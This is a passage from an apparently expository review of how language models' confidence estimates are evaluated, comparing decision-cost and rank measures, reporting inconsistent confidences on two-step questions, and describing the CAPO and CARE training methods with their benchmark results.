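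A user who cannot state costs can instead set a maximum error rate, choose a threshold on some labelled answers, and check it on others. Stricter limits require more answers for the check: showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers, all correct, and showing that it is below 1% takes at least 299.

### Should decision cost replace rank measures?

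In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate uncertainty by the losses from the decisions it leads to. They object to measures that depend only on order, because these don't penalise a score like the overconfident version of P. For their own measure, they assume that the user accepts an answer when its stated chance of being wrong is at most the loss from rejecting it divided by the loss from an error. They then average the resulting loss over all possible rejection losses, with weights set by the parameter n. Setting n = 0 gives the most weight to small rejection losses, so it penalises confident errors most.

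With n = 1, every rejection cost has the same weight. For open-ended questions, the measure then simplifies to the error rate plus the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. It therefore rewards a more accurate model as well as better uncertainty, as AUARC does.

Estienne and colleagues tested the measure on 455 TriviaQA questions with hand-checked labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and the probability of the whole answer had almost the same area under the risk–coverage curve (0.024 and 0.025). With n = 0, stated confidence had a higher decision cost (0.462 versus 0.272) because it was more often high on wrong answers. With n = 1, the costs were nearly equal (0.188 and 0.182), so the size of the difference depends heavily on which rejection costs matter.

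There are good arguments for rank measures. A strictly monotone map changes the threshold a user needs, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that it doesn't change which answers are accepted when the share accepted is fixed. Estienne and colleagues concede that their measures may not suit users who set thresholds from data and don't need to interpret the scores. Order is also harder to repair than probabilities. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proves that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities from an optimal ranking, and Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that 100 labels can help a lot.

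Decision cost therefore seems the better measure for users who act on the stated values without labels of their own, and ranking seems better for developers who can recalibrate. But these replies support AUROC more than RCE, which cannot distinguish score P from score Q.

### Incoherent confidence

Matta and colleagues make a different criticism, which applies to both calibration and rank measures. Calibration depends on the mix of questions and does not test whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another. They tested consistency with questions that require two steps, such as finding a person and then a fact about that person. A model that can answer the full question should be at least as confident once it is told the answer to the first step.

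They measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. On 31% of the questions, confidence was higher for the full question than for the easier one. Some of these cases must be noise, since agreement among 16 answers can have a standard error of up to 0.125. Stated confidence was higher for the full question in only 4.9% of cases, but mainly because it was almost always near certainty. When Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidences in different answers to one question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

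RCE does not detect such contradictions because it does not compare related questions. Strictly monotone recalibration cannot remove them either, since it preserves the order of the confidences. The contradictions may not matter much to a user who accepts or refers each answer separately, but they matter more for a system that combines confidences from several steps.

### Training models to order their confidence

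Several 2026 methods train models directly to rank their answers better by confidence. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for ranking as a training target because a label of right or wrong is not itself a probability, so pushing confidence towards 1 or 0 trains the model to be more certain than the evidence supports. Ranking only requires the model to give better answers higher confidence than worse ones.

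Wang and colleagues trained two maths models with CAPO. They prove that GRPO, the standard method, in effect maximises the average gap in log-probability per token between right and wrong answers. That average can grow when already well-separated pairs of right and wrong answers move further apart, even if other pairs remain in the wrong order. CAPO uses a loss that levels off once a pair is well separated, so training concentrates on the misordered pairs. It also ignores right answers that look like lucky guesses and wrong answers that look nearly right, based on the original model's perplexity.

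On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO, while the 7-billion-parameter model had 0.79 and 0.54. Accuracy was similar or better with CAPO. Using confidence to choose among sampled answers on AIME 2024 and 2025 raised accuracy by five percentage points for both models. This AUROC compares answers to the same question, so it does not show whether confidence can identify which questions a model should skip.

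*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains for that ability with a method called CARE. It pools a model's answers to different questions, sorts them by stated confidence, and finds the threshold that accepts the most answers within a given error rate. It then rewards the model for placing right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it. Further rewards encourage varied confidence values.

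The table compares CARE with RLCR by the share of answers that Qwen2.5-7B could give with an error rate of at most 5%. RLCR rewards each confidence for being close to 1 when the answer is right and close to 0 when it is wrong.

| Training questions | Test questions | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Maths | General knowledge and reasoning | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
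| HotpotQA | Other subjects, including maths | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Ties explain part of the difference. With RLCR, the model used only a few round values, so a user had to accept or reject answers in large blocks. Rewarding varied values without the threshold reward raised coverage on maths to 16.3%, and adding the threshold reward raised it to 42.4%.

The gains were not universal. After maths training, accuracy on general questions was lower with CARE (53.6%) than with RLCR (56.6%). For a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, coverage at a 5% error rate on unfamiliar subjects fell from 7.8% to 5.0% after training on HotpotQA.

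CARE's threshold reward also does not require a confidence of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach kept a reward for matching the labels too, but removing it made little difference to coverage. Anyone who wants to read CARE's confidences as probabilities should therefore check them against labelled answers first.
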